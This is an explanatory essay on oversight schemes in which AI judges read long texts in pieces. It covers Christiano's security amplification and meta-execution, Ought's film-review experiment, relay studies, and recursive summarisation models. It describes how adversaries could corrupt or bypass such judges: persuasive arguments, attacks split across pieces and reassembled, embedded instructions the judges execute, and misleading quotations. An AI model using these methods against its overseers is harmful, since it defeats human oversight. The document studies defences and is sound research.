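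If the company wants the doctor to think better of the drug overall, cancelling the signs works against that aim, because tilts that cancel in the scores will tend to cancel in her mind too. Cancelling helps the company only when passages that affect her differently count the same in the score. For example, the company might praise the drug in the summary and dosing advice, which she reads, and be unusually modest about it in appendices that she never opens. A supervisor who thought of this could subtract the appendix scores from the rest and recover the full ten standard deviations.

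A supervisor can test many such guesses, since they all reuse the same scores. Among a million ways of combining honest scores, the most extreme result would typically be about five standard deviations, far short of ten. But there are more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ ways to divide 10,000 passages into two groups, and a supervisor who could try them all would find a difference of about 80 standard deviations in any honest file. Somebody therefore has to draw up a fairly short list of suspicious patterns before looking.

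### Cash deposits at three branches

Banks in the United States face a simpler version of this problem. They must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so a customer may try to avoid a report by splitting a large deposit into small ones. eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, a federal regulation, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000, in or out, in one business day. The bank must count all its domestic branches together, as FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, guidance for bank examiners, also stresses. If a bank knows that one customer has deposited $4,000 in cash at each of three branches on the same day, it must report $12,000, even though no teller saw more than $4,000. It could not calculate that total if tellers passed on only the deposits above $10,000.

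Dollars are easier to add than tilts because everyone agrees on the unit and the direction, but the bank still needs to know which transactions belong together. This rule doesn't cover adding up deposits that a customer makes at three different banks, on three different days, or through friends whose connection the bank doesn't know about. A neighbouring rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) therefore forbids anyone to structure transactions for the purpose of evading the report. AI developers also have to work out which requests belong together. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who divided their work into innocent-seeming tasks and withheld its purpose from the model.

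## Christiano's plan to break up messages that could corrupt the judge

The judges in the cases so far worked honestly. Paul Christiano calls a text that makes a judge stop working honestly an attack. It might be a threat, a trick, a clever argument for sabotage, or something that exploits a bug in the software the judge uses to read it. He wants to protect judges that are corrigible, meaning that they cooperate with the people they work for by answering honestly, volunteering useful information, following instructions and helping to correct mistakes.

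### Ten copies and one argument

Extra copies protect against occasional misbehaviour as well as random mistakes. Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he would suddenly want to wreck everything. If three copies of him vote, and their bad days are independent, two or more will have a bad day at the same time on only about three days in a trillion.

An attack is different because whatever persuades one copy is likely to persuade the others. Suppose a text corrupts 90% of the copies that read it. If ten copies vote, a majority will be corrupted 99.8% of the time, so the vote is less safe than a single judge. If the text corrupts only 10% of copies, the chance of a corrupted majority is about 1 in 7,000. Voting therefore helps only against attacks that usually fail.

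A model that imitates a person well will also imitate the person's weaknesses. Training another system to win the judge's approval makes these weaknesses more dangerous, because the training searches for whatever gets approval and may find the inputs on which the judge is least reasonable.

Christiano therefore wants to make the judges harder to attack, which he calls security amplification. The process starts with a judge, A, that answers in a second. Many copies of A form a group, A⁺, that takes a day to answer but is much harder to attack. A fast model then learns to imitate A⁺, and the process repeats with that model as the new A. He measures security by how difficult it is to find an input that makes the system behave badly, and each round should multiply that difficulty. If every round doubles it, ten rounds make an attack 1,024 times as hard to find, whereas adding the original difficulty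 ten times would make it only 11 times as hard. The first judge must already be fairly secure, because the method can do little if random questions often corrupt it.

### Meta-execution

In 2016 Christiano proposed using meta-execution to break up inputs that could corrupt a judge. In meta-execution, copies of the judge answer a question by passing each other short messages, and no copy reads the whole input. A message is a text that can contain pointers to other messages or to other copies.

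Suppose the input is the drug company's report. The first judge sees only the question "Is the report [red] honest?", where [red] is a pointer to the report. It can open a pointer, create a new copy of itself, send a copy a message and read the reply, or answer whoever asked and finish. It might ask a new copy for the main result of [red]. That copy consults others about the chapters and sends back [blue], a pointer to the report's statement that 90% of the patients who completed the trial improved. Without opening [blue], the first judge can ask another copy which patients [blue] leaves out. If the reply is "those who left early", the judge can ask why they left. Together, the judges would catch the company even though none of them has read the whole report, but only because one of them asked which patients were left out.

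The system never changes a message or a copy. When A answers a question, this creates a new copy, A′, that remembers the exchange, and the old A remains available with no memory of it. Later questions can therefore go to a copy that has not read anything suspicious. The first judge also gets a budget, for example a billion operations. Opening or sending a message uses one operation, and a judge who asks a question has to give up part of its budget for the answer. Nobody has to see the final output in full, because the system can request its first character, then the rest of the string, and so on.

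Only the judges at the leaves see pieces of the adversary's text directly. The text the other judges read depends partly on the adversary and partly on their fellow judges, who try not to pass on anything harmful. Christiano hopes that an adversary would have to do extra work to overcome their efforts.

### A phrase, an argument and an intuition

Christiano's simplest example is a judge that, unknown to anyone, fails badly whenever it reads the words "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, a sentence containing those words arrives as a pointer to a list of words, and a different copy of the judge opens each one. Other copies question them and work out that the sentence is about somebody who lacks some property, that the property is taking part in some activity, and so on. The group can understand the sentence even though no single copy reads the three words together.

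A judge could still write the fatal phrase by accident while describing what it has learned. If the judges vary their wording at random, the adversary can't count on the phrase appearing at any particular point, and voting can deal with the occasional accident. Varying the wording would not help much if the fatal phrase were as common as "one more", but Christiano thinks such a fragile judge was a bad place to start. Splitting everything into words would be slow, so one round of amplification can divide a long message into sentences and another can divide the sentences into words.

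An unreasonably compelling argument, one that persuades the judge without giving it a good reason, is harder to handle. Christiano worries that an AI system much cleverer than people could write one. Splitting the argument into words does not help, because somebody eventually has to decide whether the conclusion follows. He proposes that judges evaluate the argument more abstractly. One judge would decide whether [x] follows from [a] and [b], and another would review the record of such decisions and decide whether it should have convinced anyone.

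If the group still accepts a bad argument, a single step may have fooled the judge who checked it, and another round of amplification can break that step down further. If no single step did, the judge who reviewed the record of the evaluation was wrong to find it convincing. An adversary might exploit this with an argument that is convincing, whose record of evaluation is also convincing, whose record of *that* evaluation is convincing too, and so on. Christiano calls this a fixed point. If a fixed point exists, attacking the system is never harder than finding it, however many rounds of amplification the developers run.

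Christiano found it hard to think of a plausible example. He also suspected that an argument that survives all this scrutiny may be convincing for reasons we would endorse. This is somewhat reassuring about arguments with a bad step. It is less reassuring about the drug company's report, where every step can be correct and the reviewer may never learn that something is missing, so the record of a careless evaluation could look good at every level.

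His last example is a broken intuition. People answer some questions in twenty seconds without being able to say how, and an adversary can try to make a decision depend on a question where the quick answer is badly wrong. For example, a thought experiment about simulations and torture might frighten the judge into a silly answer. Christiano would ask the judge many random variants of the question, look for reasons to distrust its intuition on that subject, and treat its reaction as one piece of evidence among others. If none of this discredits the intuition, he doubts we have grounds to call it a vulnerability. That seems too generous, because an intuition can be wrong in the same way across every variant, just as ten copies can be wrong in the same way about one argument.

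Some of these claims are easy to test with people in place of the copies. Christiano suggested picking a simple idea and seeing whether a group could make decisions about hostile inputs without any member encountering that idea. He spent part of a summer experimenting with meta-execution in a programming project, which made him more optimistic about the claims, though not about meta-execution as a practical way to automate programming.

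### How simple a question has to be

By 2018 Christiano had a more formal version of the argument. He hopes that the simplest attack on one judge (with complexity kᴬ) is more complex than the hardest questions the judges answer without splitting them (with complexity k⁰). A question complicated enough to contain an attack would then reach the judges only in pieces too simple to contain one. An attack on the group would have to be more complex than an attack on an individual, and building groups out of groups would further increase the complexity required.

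To define complexity, he imagines a well-meaning person who picks questions at random in a variety of ways. Sometimes the person types random characters, and sometimes asks about something that happened to them. Half the time, they pick a random question and then choose one of the subquestions that would come up in answering it. If µ(Q) is the probability of getting question Q, its complexity is

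k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, a question that comes up once in 1,024 tries has a complexity of 10 bits, and each additional bit doubles the number of tries.

Splitting a question doesn't automatically produce simpler ones. Suppose Q has 16 subquestions, and Q′ is one of them. The person follows a question down to a subquestion half the time and chooses among the 16 at random, so Q contributes µ(Q) × ½ × 1/16 = µ(Q)/32 to the probability of Q′. If nothing else leads to Q′, it can be as much as 5 bits more complex than Q (2⁵ = 32). If 32 equally likely questions lead to Q′, their contributions add up to µ(Q), so Q′ is no more complex than Q, and with more than 32 it is simpler. Someone who sees only Q′ can't tell which of the 32 it came from, so to be no more complex than Q, each of the 16 subquestions has to leave out about 5 bits of information about its parent. "When did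 [a] happen?" leaves out this kind of information, since it comes up whether somebody wants to know if [a] caused the Great Depression or was a consequence of the Spanish flu.

This requirement is awkward for a judge looking for distributed deception, who has to connect particular facts. Pointers help somewhat. "Does the rule in [a] change who is counted in [b]?" could be asked about thousands of reports, and it is the right question for the drug company's report. But somebody has to choose page 40 and page 212 as [a] and [b], and the judge who answers has to find out what those pages say. Christiano was sure that this definition was not the right one and expected to find a better one.

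The argument also depends on the value of kᴬ, which Christiano proposed to estimate by testing. A person who writes one question every 30 seconds in a 40-hour week produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. He suspected that deliberately looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as asking random questions. A team could therefore test the equivalent of 100 million random questions, and he would be surprised if they found an attack on a careful judge. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attack and quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰, but he did not know how many questions between those two numbers it would take for attacks to start appearing. Testing won't settle this, because even if deliberate search found attacks 1,000 times as often, the team of ten would need about 5 × 10²⁰ years to cover the equivalent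 of 10³⁰ random questions.

William Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, translates these numbers into amounts of text. A set of 10⁸ possible inputs corresponds to about ten words of typical English, or two words if the writer can choose freely from a vocabulary of 10,000. A set of 10³⁰ corresponds to about 38 words of typical English, or seven freely chosen words. The drug company's rule, "For safety, doctors withdraw any patient whose condition worsens in the first month", has thirteen words, so a judge held to the more cautious limit of 10⁸ inputs could not read the whole sentence.

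Saunders also notes that once the number of possible inputs is limited, we could record the person's response to each one and replace the person with a table. At Christiano's rate, filling in a table of 10⁸ entries would take about 500 person-years. Nobody proposes doing this, but the idea is a useful check on whether judges with such short inputs could do a task, because anyone who doubts that a great many copies of the table could do it should also doubt that the judges could.

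Testing a careful person would not show whether a model that imitates them is safe. Christiano accepts that security amplification removes only the weaknesses that came from the human, and that training can introduce new ones. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, considers plans in which helper models train or check a main model, and expects the helpers to be exploitable. It subjectively rates the risk as medium for amplification by imitation and high for debate, because the main model under amplification is well able to exploit its helpers but has little incentive to, while in debate it has a strong incentive. These ratings treat the model in training as the adversary. An adversary who wrote the document, like the drug company, has an incentive however the judges were trained.

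### When the tree puts the attack back together

An adversary can spread an attack over many pieces, each simple enough to be safe, and rely on the judges to reassemble it. The tree of judges does this in the same way that it recovers a secret split into shares. If the reassembled message is a corrupting argument, it reaches a judge near the root, who has the most influence over the verdict.

Limiting the length of each message is not enough, because three short replies could together corrupt a judge who reads them all. Christiano's definitions let a query be a whole conversation and treat an attack as a sequence of messages, so the limit has to cover everything that one copy of the judge reads. In meta-execution, the reassembled message can also stay behind a pointer while judges answer small questions about it. The adversary then needs an argument that still corrupts its reader after other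 judges have summarised it in a few words. That should rule out attacks that depend on exact wording, but some arguments survive being summarised.

In 2022, a doctoral student in philosophy argued that adversarial questions, which turn a judge against its original goals, are a real but manageable danger for HCH. In one example, a researcher in the tree runs a theorem-proving program that returns a valid proof that someone will torture copies of the researcher unless the researcher follows the instructions in the proof. The proposed remedies included a rulebook that forbids open-ended searches and lets judges decline dangerous questions, tight limits on message length, and extra judges who read the other judges' records, which would require roughly twice the resources.

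The student thought it would be hard, though perhaps not impossible, to win over a thoughtful person in 280 characters. A critic replied that the first 280 characters only need to make the reader ask a question whose answer continues the persuasion. Another participant pointed out that a pattern of flashing lights would spread badly through HCH, because small copying errors would ruin it. The messages that spread well are those that people repair as they pass them on, and these probably look like exaggerated versions of ordinary human ideas. If so, paraphrasing offers little protection against the attacks most likely to spread.

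Another objection was that an outside adversary could use its own AI system to search for a message that looks innocent but leads a judge deep in the tree to write the corrupting question. The student answered that he had assumed no such adversary would have access to HCH and had worried only about what HCH might come across in its own research. That assumption may be reasonable for a research assistant working on its developers' questions, but we can't make it for judges whose job is to read documents written by other people or AI systems.

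The adversary may not need to corrupt any judge. In 2018 Christiano offered a $10,000 prize for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, and one entrant pointed out that meta-execution can run any computer program. Judges could keep the program's memory behind one pointer and its current position behind another, then carry out one harmless step at a time. If an adversary can write a document so that the judges treat part of it as instructions, the adversary can decide the answer while every judge behaves properly. Attackers already exploit ordinary software in a similar way, by chaining together fragments of code that were harmless in their original places. Saunders added that judges who see very little may find such inputs harder to detect, so the system as a whole could lose some of the security that each judge gains.

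### Harmless questions that add up to a bad plan

Christiano had already noticed that a group can behave badly when all its members behave well, even without an adversary. Suppose a judge deciding what to do asks "What does the user want?", receives a description of the user's values, and then asks "What behaviour is best according to those values?" Both questions sound sensible, but together they make the tree search for the plan that scores highest on a description that is probably wrong in places, and that plan may exploit the mistakes. The resulting behaviour also no longer defers to the user, who might have wanted to correct the description.

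Further security amplification doesn't solve this, because no judge has been attacked. Christiano says the people who train the system would need to understand which kinds of optimisation are dangerous and avoid starting them. He thinks a sufficiently paranoid person might manage this today, but he mainly relies on further theoretical progress.

He also worries about ideas that spread through the group because other judges keep passing them on. Over time, this selection could produce patterns that pursue their own goals. He expects that applying security and reliability amplification to whole groups will probably deal with these patterns, though he calls the question complicated and confusing.

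### Translating a sentence that nobody reads

Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the plan, objected that people can do some things only when they see the whole input. A good translator has learned from thousands of examples how French sentences correspond to English ones, but can't write that knowledge down as rules and can use it only by reading a sentence and translating it. If no judge may read a whole sentence, the group can't use this skill, even though every member has it.

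Christiano proposes to break the task up anyway and accept worse translations. After enough rounds, the judges might not know any French and could only advise the user to consult a dictionary. He describes an impoverished judge who can respond only to the billion most common questions. This would be acceptable if such judges were still universal, meaning enough of them working together could become as clever as we like. They could then learn how to use outside information, including human translators, without having the translators' knowledge themselves.

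Dai was not satisfied, because a safe system that translates badly will lose to an unsafe one that translates well. He could see no way to match the best translation software unless each person acted as a single component of a neural network and ignored everything they knew about language. Christiano thought the judges could work through meanings instead. His example was a sentence Dai had suggested, about unruly pupils who "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". A judge divides it just before "couldn't", asks other judges for the most plausible meanings of each half, then asks which pairs of meanings fit together. Further questions cover idioms, grammar and how people use similar phrases elsewhere.

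This finds the obvious meaning. Dai had chosen the sentence because it also has a subtler one, and Christiano admitted that finding it would take a much larger tree, perhaps with a search of a big collection of texts. Dai also noted that the judges would now need to be good at linguistics, which may be harder for a machine to learn than translation. If linguists are wrong about something, every copy will be wrong about it too, so another vote won't help. When a customer sends back a bad translation, it's also unclear how the system could find the faulty judgment among the huge number that contributed to it. Saunders suggested starting from the correct answer and tracing the error down through the subquestions. That seems workable for a mistranslated word, but harder when the system evaluated two meanings of a sentence in two large subtrees and chose the wrong one.

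A game about images provides some evidence for Christiano's side. In his account, which Saunders quotes, two debaters argue about what a picture shows, and the judge may look at only a single pixel. One debater might say that the picture shows a cat because it has pointed ears, defend this by saying that two lines meet at about 60 degrees, and continue down to that pixel. Christiano had played three rounds and believed that the honest player could win quite easily. The game suggests that some skills that seem indivisible can be broken down, but three informal rounds are not much evidence, and a picture of a cat was not designed to mislead anybody.

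Christiano later added a note to his 2016 proposal saying that he still found the basic approach plausible, but that it was now clear meta-execution could not work on its own. The note doesn't explain why, though his later arguments suggest two reasons. Meta-execution lets judges avoid reading large inputs, but it doesn't guarantee that their questions become simple enough to be safe, and if the questions do become that simple, abilities like translation may be lost. It also doesn't prevent a series of sensible questions from adding up to a dangerous search. Either problem would mean that meta-execution has to be combined with something else, such as a strict limit on inputs or a better theory of which searches are safe.

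### Longer messages or safer ones

Saunders argues that people had been confusing two versions of Christiano's plan. In high-bandwidth oversight, a person has between fifteen minutes and a day to read as much of the input as they can and delegate the rest. In low-bandwidth oversight, every input and every reply has to come from a set small enough to check for attacks.

The high-bandwidth version is more plausible because developers could try some form of it now, and its judges can use common sense and skills they can't explain. But a copy that goes bad can send the corrupting text to the others, and a larger tree has more copies that might go bad. Christiano thought judges with high-bandwidth access might still be safe if developers found good ways to prevent the worst failures in the final model, but he considered low bandwidth the more likely solution.

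With low bandwidth, people have to work out before training how to divide difficult tasks, including philosophical ones, into questions of a few words without losing safety or ability. Saunders says that humans then work out how to reason explicitly and the AI system learns the result, instead of learning to reason from humans. Christiano estimated that if amplification works well, there is about a 50% chance it will rest on a core of reasoning that people explicitly understand, and a 50% chance it will rest on a messy core learned from humans.

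Saunders warned against crediting one version of the plan with the appeal of both. Someone may find the plan plausible because they picture a person reading for fifteen minutes, and then be reassured by Christiano's confidence, which is mostly about judges who read only a few words. Understanding the difference made Saunders more nervous about the plan. He still thought high-bandwidth oversight was worth studying, partly as a fallback for limited tasks over a limited period. If people who can read whole pages can't divide up a hard problem, people who can read only a few words certainly can't, and he thought Ought's planned experiments could help test whether the first group can.

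## Ought's experiment: people who each see one step of an argument

Saunders and four colleagues at Ought published a small version of such a test in January 2020. They wanted to know whether people could tell true claims about film reviews from false ones if each person saw only one step of an argument and not the review itself.

For each argument, an Ought employee, whom Ought calls an expert, read a random review from the critic Roger Ebert's website. The expert then wrote a claim about the review, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations", and had to be at least 90% sure that it was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. The expert also built a tree with the claim at the root, a few subclaims supporting it, and quotations from the review supporting the subclaims. If the claim was false, the expert had to make it look true. A second expert, who had also read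 the review, picked other quotations to undermine each step.

Some judges saw one subclaim with about 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 of rebuttal, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the root claim with up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttal. They had to assume the subclaims were true and estimate how likely the root claim was to be true as a result.

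Ought analysed 49 trees with 207 steps in total. Of these trees, 24 argued for true claims and 25 for false ones. The judges made 2,722 estimates, 1,552 on the full trees and 1,170 on simpler versions of the same arguments. Ought does not say how many people took part, only that at least four judged each step.

Ought combined the estimates for each step using a percentile and a threshold. If four people answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile, a quarter of the way up the list, is 17.5%. That is below a threshold of 50%, so the step fails. A tree passes only if all its steps pass, the same AND rule used to approve the drug company's report.

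### One sceptic can reject a claim

People who saw a claim with no argument at all did no better than chance. Their median estimate was 50% for true and false claims alike, so the claims didn't give themselves away. With the argument in front of them, the judges did somewhat better, but how much better depended heavily on the percentile and threshold:

| A step passes if | True claims accepted (of 24) | False claims accepted (of 25) | Trees judged correctly |
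|---|---|---|---|
| the 1st percentile is above 23% | 10 | 1 | 69% |
| the 25th percentile is above 50% | 12 | 8 | 59% |
| the median is above 75% | 6 | 4 | 55% |

Ought cared most about not accepting false claims. The first row is the setting that accepted the most true claims while ensuring that more than 80% of the claims it accepted were true. The 1st percentile is practically the lowest estimate anyone gave, and each tree received about 32 estimates, so one sceptical judge could usually reject a whole tree. This strictness helped because the judges disagreed a lot and were generous. Their average estimate was above 50% for most steps, including steps supporting false claims.

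Ought chose these settings after seeing the data, so the 69% is probably too high. Tossing a coin for each tree would do as well as the second row about one time in eight. Better evidence that the judges noticed something is that nine of the false claims, but only one of the true claims, had a step whose 25th percentile was below 25%.

Whether the tree helped is less clear. Ought also showed judges the root claims with quotations attached directly and no subclaims in between. With the best setting for that version, judges accepted 9 of 25 true claims and 2 of 26 false ones, drawn from all 51 of Ought's original trees. That is nearly as good as the result with subclaims. People can apparently catch some bad arguments from short extracts, but the experiment provides no evidence that splitting the argument into more steps helps them catch more.

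### Rich kids and slumming brats

One false claim that got through was that "the film features a group of high-school activists". Ought gives simplified versions of the two quotations that supported it. One described activists as rich kids angry at their parents, and in the other the film "becomes a movie about slumming brats". A judge who reads only these will think of teenagers and may well consider the claim more likely than not.

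Ought doesn't name the film, but both quotations match Ignatiy Vishnevetsky's review of *The East* (2013), about a former FBI agent who infiltrates an anarchist cell. Vishnevetsky complains that the film falls back on the conservative cliché that activists are just rich kids with a grudge against their parents. The characters are adults, and he calls them brats as an insult. The group's medic is a Stanford-trained former aid worker with Parkinson's-like symptoms, and another member is an expert hacker who acts as den mother to the rest. A reader of the whole review would not take these people for high-school students.

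Ought describes the pattern with probabilities. If S is the false claim, q is the quotation and t is the full text, then

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

A judge who answers 60% after seeing only q has made no mistake, and neither had the judges of the drug company's report. The drug company's report was itself misleading, but Vishnevetsky wrote an honest document, and the deception comes entirely from the choice of quotations. An adversary who can decide what the judges see can therefore mislead them without having written any of the text.

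A longer text makes this easier. A typical review of about 5,000 characters contains about 4,800 possible continuous quotations of 200 characters, and the adversary needs only one or two that mislead. A document of a million words contains several million.

The second expert chooses from the same text but has a harder job. Sometimes a quotation of 300 characters would have restored the context, but the limit was 200. In other cases the context was spread over the whole review. Ought puts the activists in this second group because the review never states their ages in a single sentence. That may be too pessimistic, since "a Stanford-trained former aid worker" takes only 36 characters and shows that at least one of them is not in high school. However, a judge could still suppose that the medic was the only adult in a group of teenagers, and ruling that out would take several more quotations.

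### The film and its political statement

A second false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite China's ban. Its four subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements about Chinese history, emphasised its criticism of Chinese communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban.

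All four subclaims can be true while the root is false. The fourth says the reviewer was excited about the spread of *the film*, but the root says the reviewer was glad about the spread of its *political statement*. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The change is easy to miss because the first three subclaims are political, and by the time a judge reaches the fourth, politics seems to be what the reviewer cares about.

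This failure differs from the one with the activists because the judge of the root could see both wordings and should have noticed that nothing connected them. The second expert could not point out the gap, because rebuttals could contain only quotations from the film review. Ought proposed letting the second expert write claims as well. The expert could then have pointed out that the reviewer praised the film's art and not its politics, which would probably have been enough to correct the judge's mistake.

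### What Ought blamed

Ought examined the errors made with the setting in the second row of the table. Ought lists nine false claims that passed, although its accuracy figures imply eight. The judges overlooked that key evidence was missing in eight of the nine cases, and individual steps were too complex in eight. Three cases involved ambiguous or figurative language that was hard to rebut, and in two the second expert had chosen poor rebuttals. Ought also decided that three of the nine claims were not clearly false, so the judges may not have been wrong about those.

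Twelve true claims failed. In eight cases, mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and trees contributed substantially. Others failed because the evidence was indirect. One review describes a character called Ruth who deals with a racist at work, gets stuck in traffic behind a truck belching smoke, and then has a stranger spoil the plot of her book. No single sentence in the paragraph reveals much about whether the film is good, but a reader gets the impression that the reviewer liked it. A few short quotations can't convey that impression, for much the same reason that a single slanted passage in the drug company's file can't prove the company's guilt.

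Ought mostly blamed the materials and the instructions. It wanted clearer claims, simpler steps and more training for the judges, and it took the wide disagreement between judges as a sign that the task was unclear. Its only criticism of the method was that small trees have fundamental limits, which made some true claims fail, and it expected larger trees to do better. It had not tried any of these remedies. Simpler steps and better training might well have helped judges catch the change from the film to its political statement. They would help less with the activists, because a well-trained judge would still see only the same two quotations.

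### How good the liars were

The people who wrote the false arguments were fairly weak adversaries. They were employees who understood the purpose of the experiment, and Ought warns that this may have biased them. Ought reports no reward for getting a false claim accepted. The same person chose each claim and built its tree, and was told to pick claims that a tree of this size could support well, so the results may not hold for claims that somebody else chooses. Ought also suggests checking whether experts are worse at supporting false claims than true ones. If they are, the experiment would make false claims look easier to catch than they really are.

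The reviews were short too. A 5,000-character review takes about three and a half minutes to read. This let the experts read everything and say what was true, but it left the writers little material to work with. Some judges also saw more than one step of the same tree, although Ought tried to avoid this and discarded estimates from people who said it had influenced them.

A more capable adversary could make more attempts. In the strictest setting, only one false claim in 25 passed. If each new tree for a false claim had an independent 4% chance of passing, an adversary who wrote 50 trees would have an 87% chance of producing at least one that passes. An AI system could write 50 trees in minutes, and if it could predict the judges' answers, it would know which one to submit. Training that rewards approval would also select for trees that pass, even if the system made no predictions.

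The strictest setting also depended on having different people as judges. Among the seven or eight people on each step, there was often someone more suspicious than the rest, and that person's estimate determined the result. Copies of one model tend to share their errors, so taking the lowest of eight estimates from them would probably catch less.

The experiment was also unfair to the honest side, because the second expert could reply only with short quotations. An opponent as able as the adversary, and free to explain what was wrong, might have exposed both false claims above. Ought's results therefore don't show that a strong adversary would beat such an opponent, but they do show that false claims can get through when there isn't one.

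### Wentworth's objection

In the experiment, somebody who had read the whole review divided the argument into steps, but in amplification the judges have to do the dividing themselves. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that people are bad at this, in a piece he presented as a deliberately one-sided rant. He wrote that large organisations work badly even though most of the people in them mean well, because it is hard to coordinate people and hard to find places where a problem divides cleanly. For example, a business owner who knows what a contract is for and a lawyer who knows contract law usually produce a worse contract together than one person who knew both would write. He agreed that some problems divide well, such as those on assembly lines, but a plan that relies on division in general can fail at the first subproblem that nobody knows how to divide.

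Part of his evidence was an earlier experiment from 2018. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, describes how 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical puzzles for ten minutes each, passing their notes and code to the next person. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four, in a total of 48 hours of work. On one puzzle, a mistake in a single line of code went uncorrected through 41 players, because nobody could understand the program and find the mistake in ten minutes. One participant told Wentworth that the notes were mostly useless, and that eventually somebody would ignore them and solve the whole problem alone.

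Goldhaber and Evans drew a weaker conclusion. Most players worked on only a few problems, and teams might have learned to divide the work with practice. One player recalled making the most progress when the notes contained a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which didn't require understanding the whole puzzle. The relay also passed the work from one player to the next, whereas a tree gives separate subquestions to separate people.

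Critics of Wentworth's argument said that a company differs from a tree of copies. Wei Dai noted that economists usually explain why organisations are inefficient by assuming that their members want different things, whereas copies of one person would want the same things. Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups of about twenty people who shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

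A stronger reply is that developers need to work out a good procedure only once. Every new employee has to learn how a company does things, so an elaborate procedure takes more training as the company grows, but once one copy of a model has learned a procedure, every copy can use it. Wentworth accepted this difference but added that if the plan depends on it, researchers should be testing it on people now. That seems right, and neither the relay nor the film reviews tested it, because neither used a team that had practised one procedure for a long time.

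Even a well-practised team would have to decide who divides the problem. If the judges do it, Wentworth's doubts apply. Ought avoided most of those doubts by having someone who had read everything divide the problem, but when that person is the adversary, the judges see only the quotations the adversary chooses.

Ought hoped to go on to deeper trees and whole collections of books, but no such results seem to have followed. As of 2026, no one appears to have published a later experiment in which people each judge one step of an argument. Human debates about physics problems tested a different procedure. In a related experiment on reading comprehension, people received an argument for a correct answer and one for an incorrect answer, each with supporting passages from a long text. They answered no more accurately than people who received no arguments, though the researchers cautioned that their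 particular set-up might explain this.

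## Language models that read long texts in pieces

In 2021, a year after Ought's experiment, researchers at OpenAI built trees over whole books, with a language model reading the pieces. Nobody had prepared the books to fool the model, so any information lost on the way up the tree was lost because the model read in pieces. Later experiments measured this loss for much better models.

### Summaries of summaries

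The OpenAI team, which included Paul Christiano, used a version of GPT-3 that could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, or about 1,500 words of English. A program cut each book into about 200 passages of some 600 tokens, and the model summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, 2021). It then summarised those summaries ten to thirteen at a time, summarised the results in groups of up to eight, and continued until one summary covered the book. For context, the model also received as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit.

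People trained the model by writing summaries themselves and by choosing the better of two that it had written. They checked each summary only against the text the model had received, which above the bottom level consisted of other summaries. This made the training practical, because reading and summarising a whole book took a person more than 13 hours, over 50 times as long as one of the small tasks. It also meant that people working at the higher levels would not correct a plausible mistake made at the bottom.

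For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent for the model to have seen, and rated its summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5, but the average was well below that of human-written summaries. Many read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he was president. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries in any of the smaller tasks, because errors from every level ended up in them. Checking only the smaller tasks would therefore have overestimated the quality of the whole-book summaries.

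Some errors came from reading a passage without the surrounding text. In *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks the main character for her hand, and the rest of the chapter shows that the request is for a dance. The model had only the passage, so it wrote that she was asked for "her hand in marriage". A judge comparing the summary with the passage alone would have had little reason to object.

Other details disappeared because they become important only later. A book of 120,000 tokens is reduced to a summary of at most 384, about one token in 300, and the model has to choose what to drop before it has processed the ending. Wu and colleagues cite mystery novels, where a clue may look trivial until the solution explains it. The drug company's rule about withdrawing patients is the same kind of detail. Both the mystery writer and the company hide the detail on purpose, but the writer wants readers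 to remember it in the end and the company never does.

Wu and colleagues also worried about themes that a writer builds up through small details, such as growing resentment between two characters. Each detail may be too minor for a chapter summary, so the theme never reaches the root even if it is prominent in the book. The company's 10,000 slightly tilted passages would be lost in the same way.

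A more specific question helps. In a small trial, Wu and colleagues added a question about the book to the instructions at every step of the tree. By their own count, the final text answered 29 of 100 questions correctly, compared with 10 when the model only summarised. A model told to look for patients who left a trial early will probably keep the rule on page 40. But this method required knowing the question before the reading began and running the whole tree again for each question.

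### A model that decides how to divide the text

OpenAI's program divided every book in the same mechanical way. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model decide how to divide the text. They store the long text as a variable in a Python session and tell the model only how long it is and how it begins. The model then inspects the text by writing code, which can print an extract, search for a word, split the text at its chapter headings, or send each chapter to another copy of the model with a question. The session stores the replies as new variables, and the model sees only the beginning of anything the code prints. It reads that output and writes more code until it has an answer.

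The variable works like a pointer in Ought's and Christiano's schemes, but the pieces are far larger. According to the instructions for GPT-5, each call can handle around 500,000 characters, about as much as a novel, so a developer could not easily check a call's answer against a person's. In the simplest version, the calls go to an ordinary model. In deeper versions, each call gets its own session and can divide its piece further. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a formal version in which a call starts with only its question and returns only its answer.

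The method works well on texts far too long for a model to take in at once. In one test, each question came with 1,000 documents totalling 6 to 11 million tokens, while GPT-5 could take in 272,000. With GPT-5 writing the code and the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the calls, the system answered 91.3% of the questions correctly, at an average cost of $0.99 per question. Zhang and colleagues estimate that reading all the documents with GPT-5-mini would cost $1.50 to $2.75, so the system must usually have skipped a large part of them. It used the model's prior knowledge of the subject to choose search terms and narrow down what to read.

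### One piece, every piece, every pair

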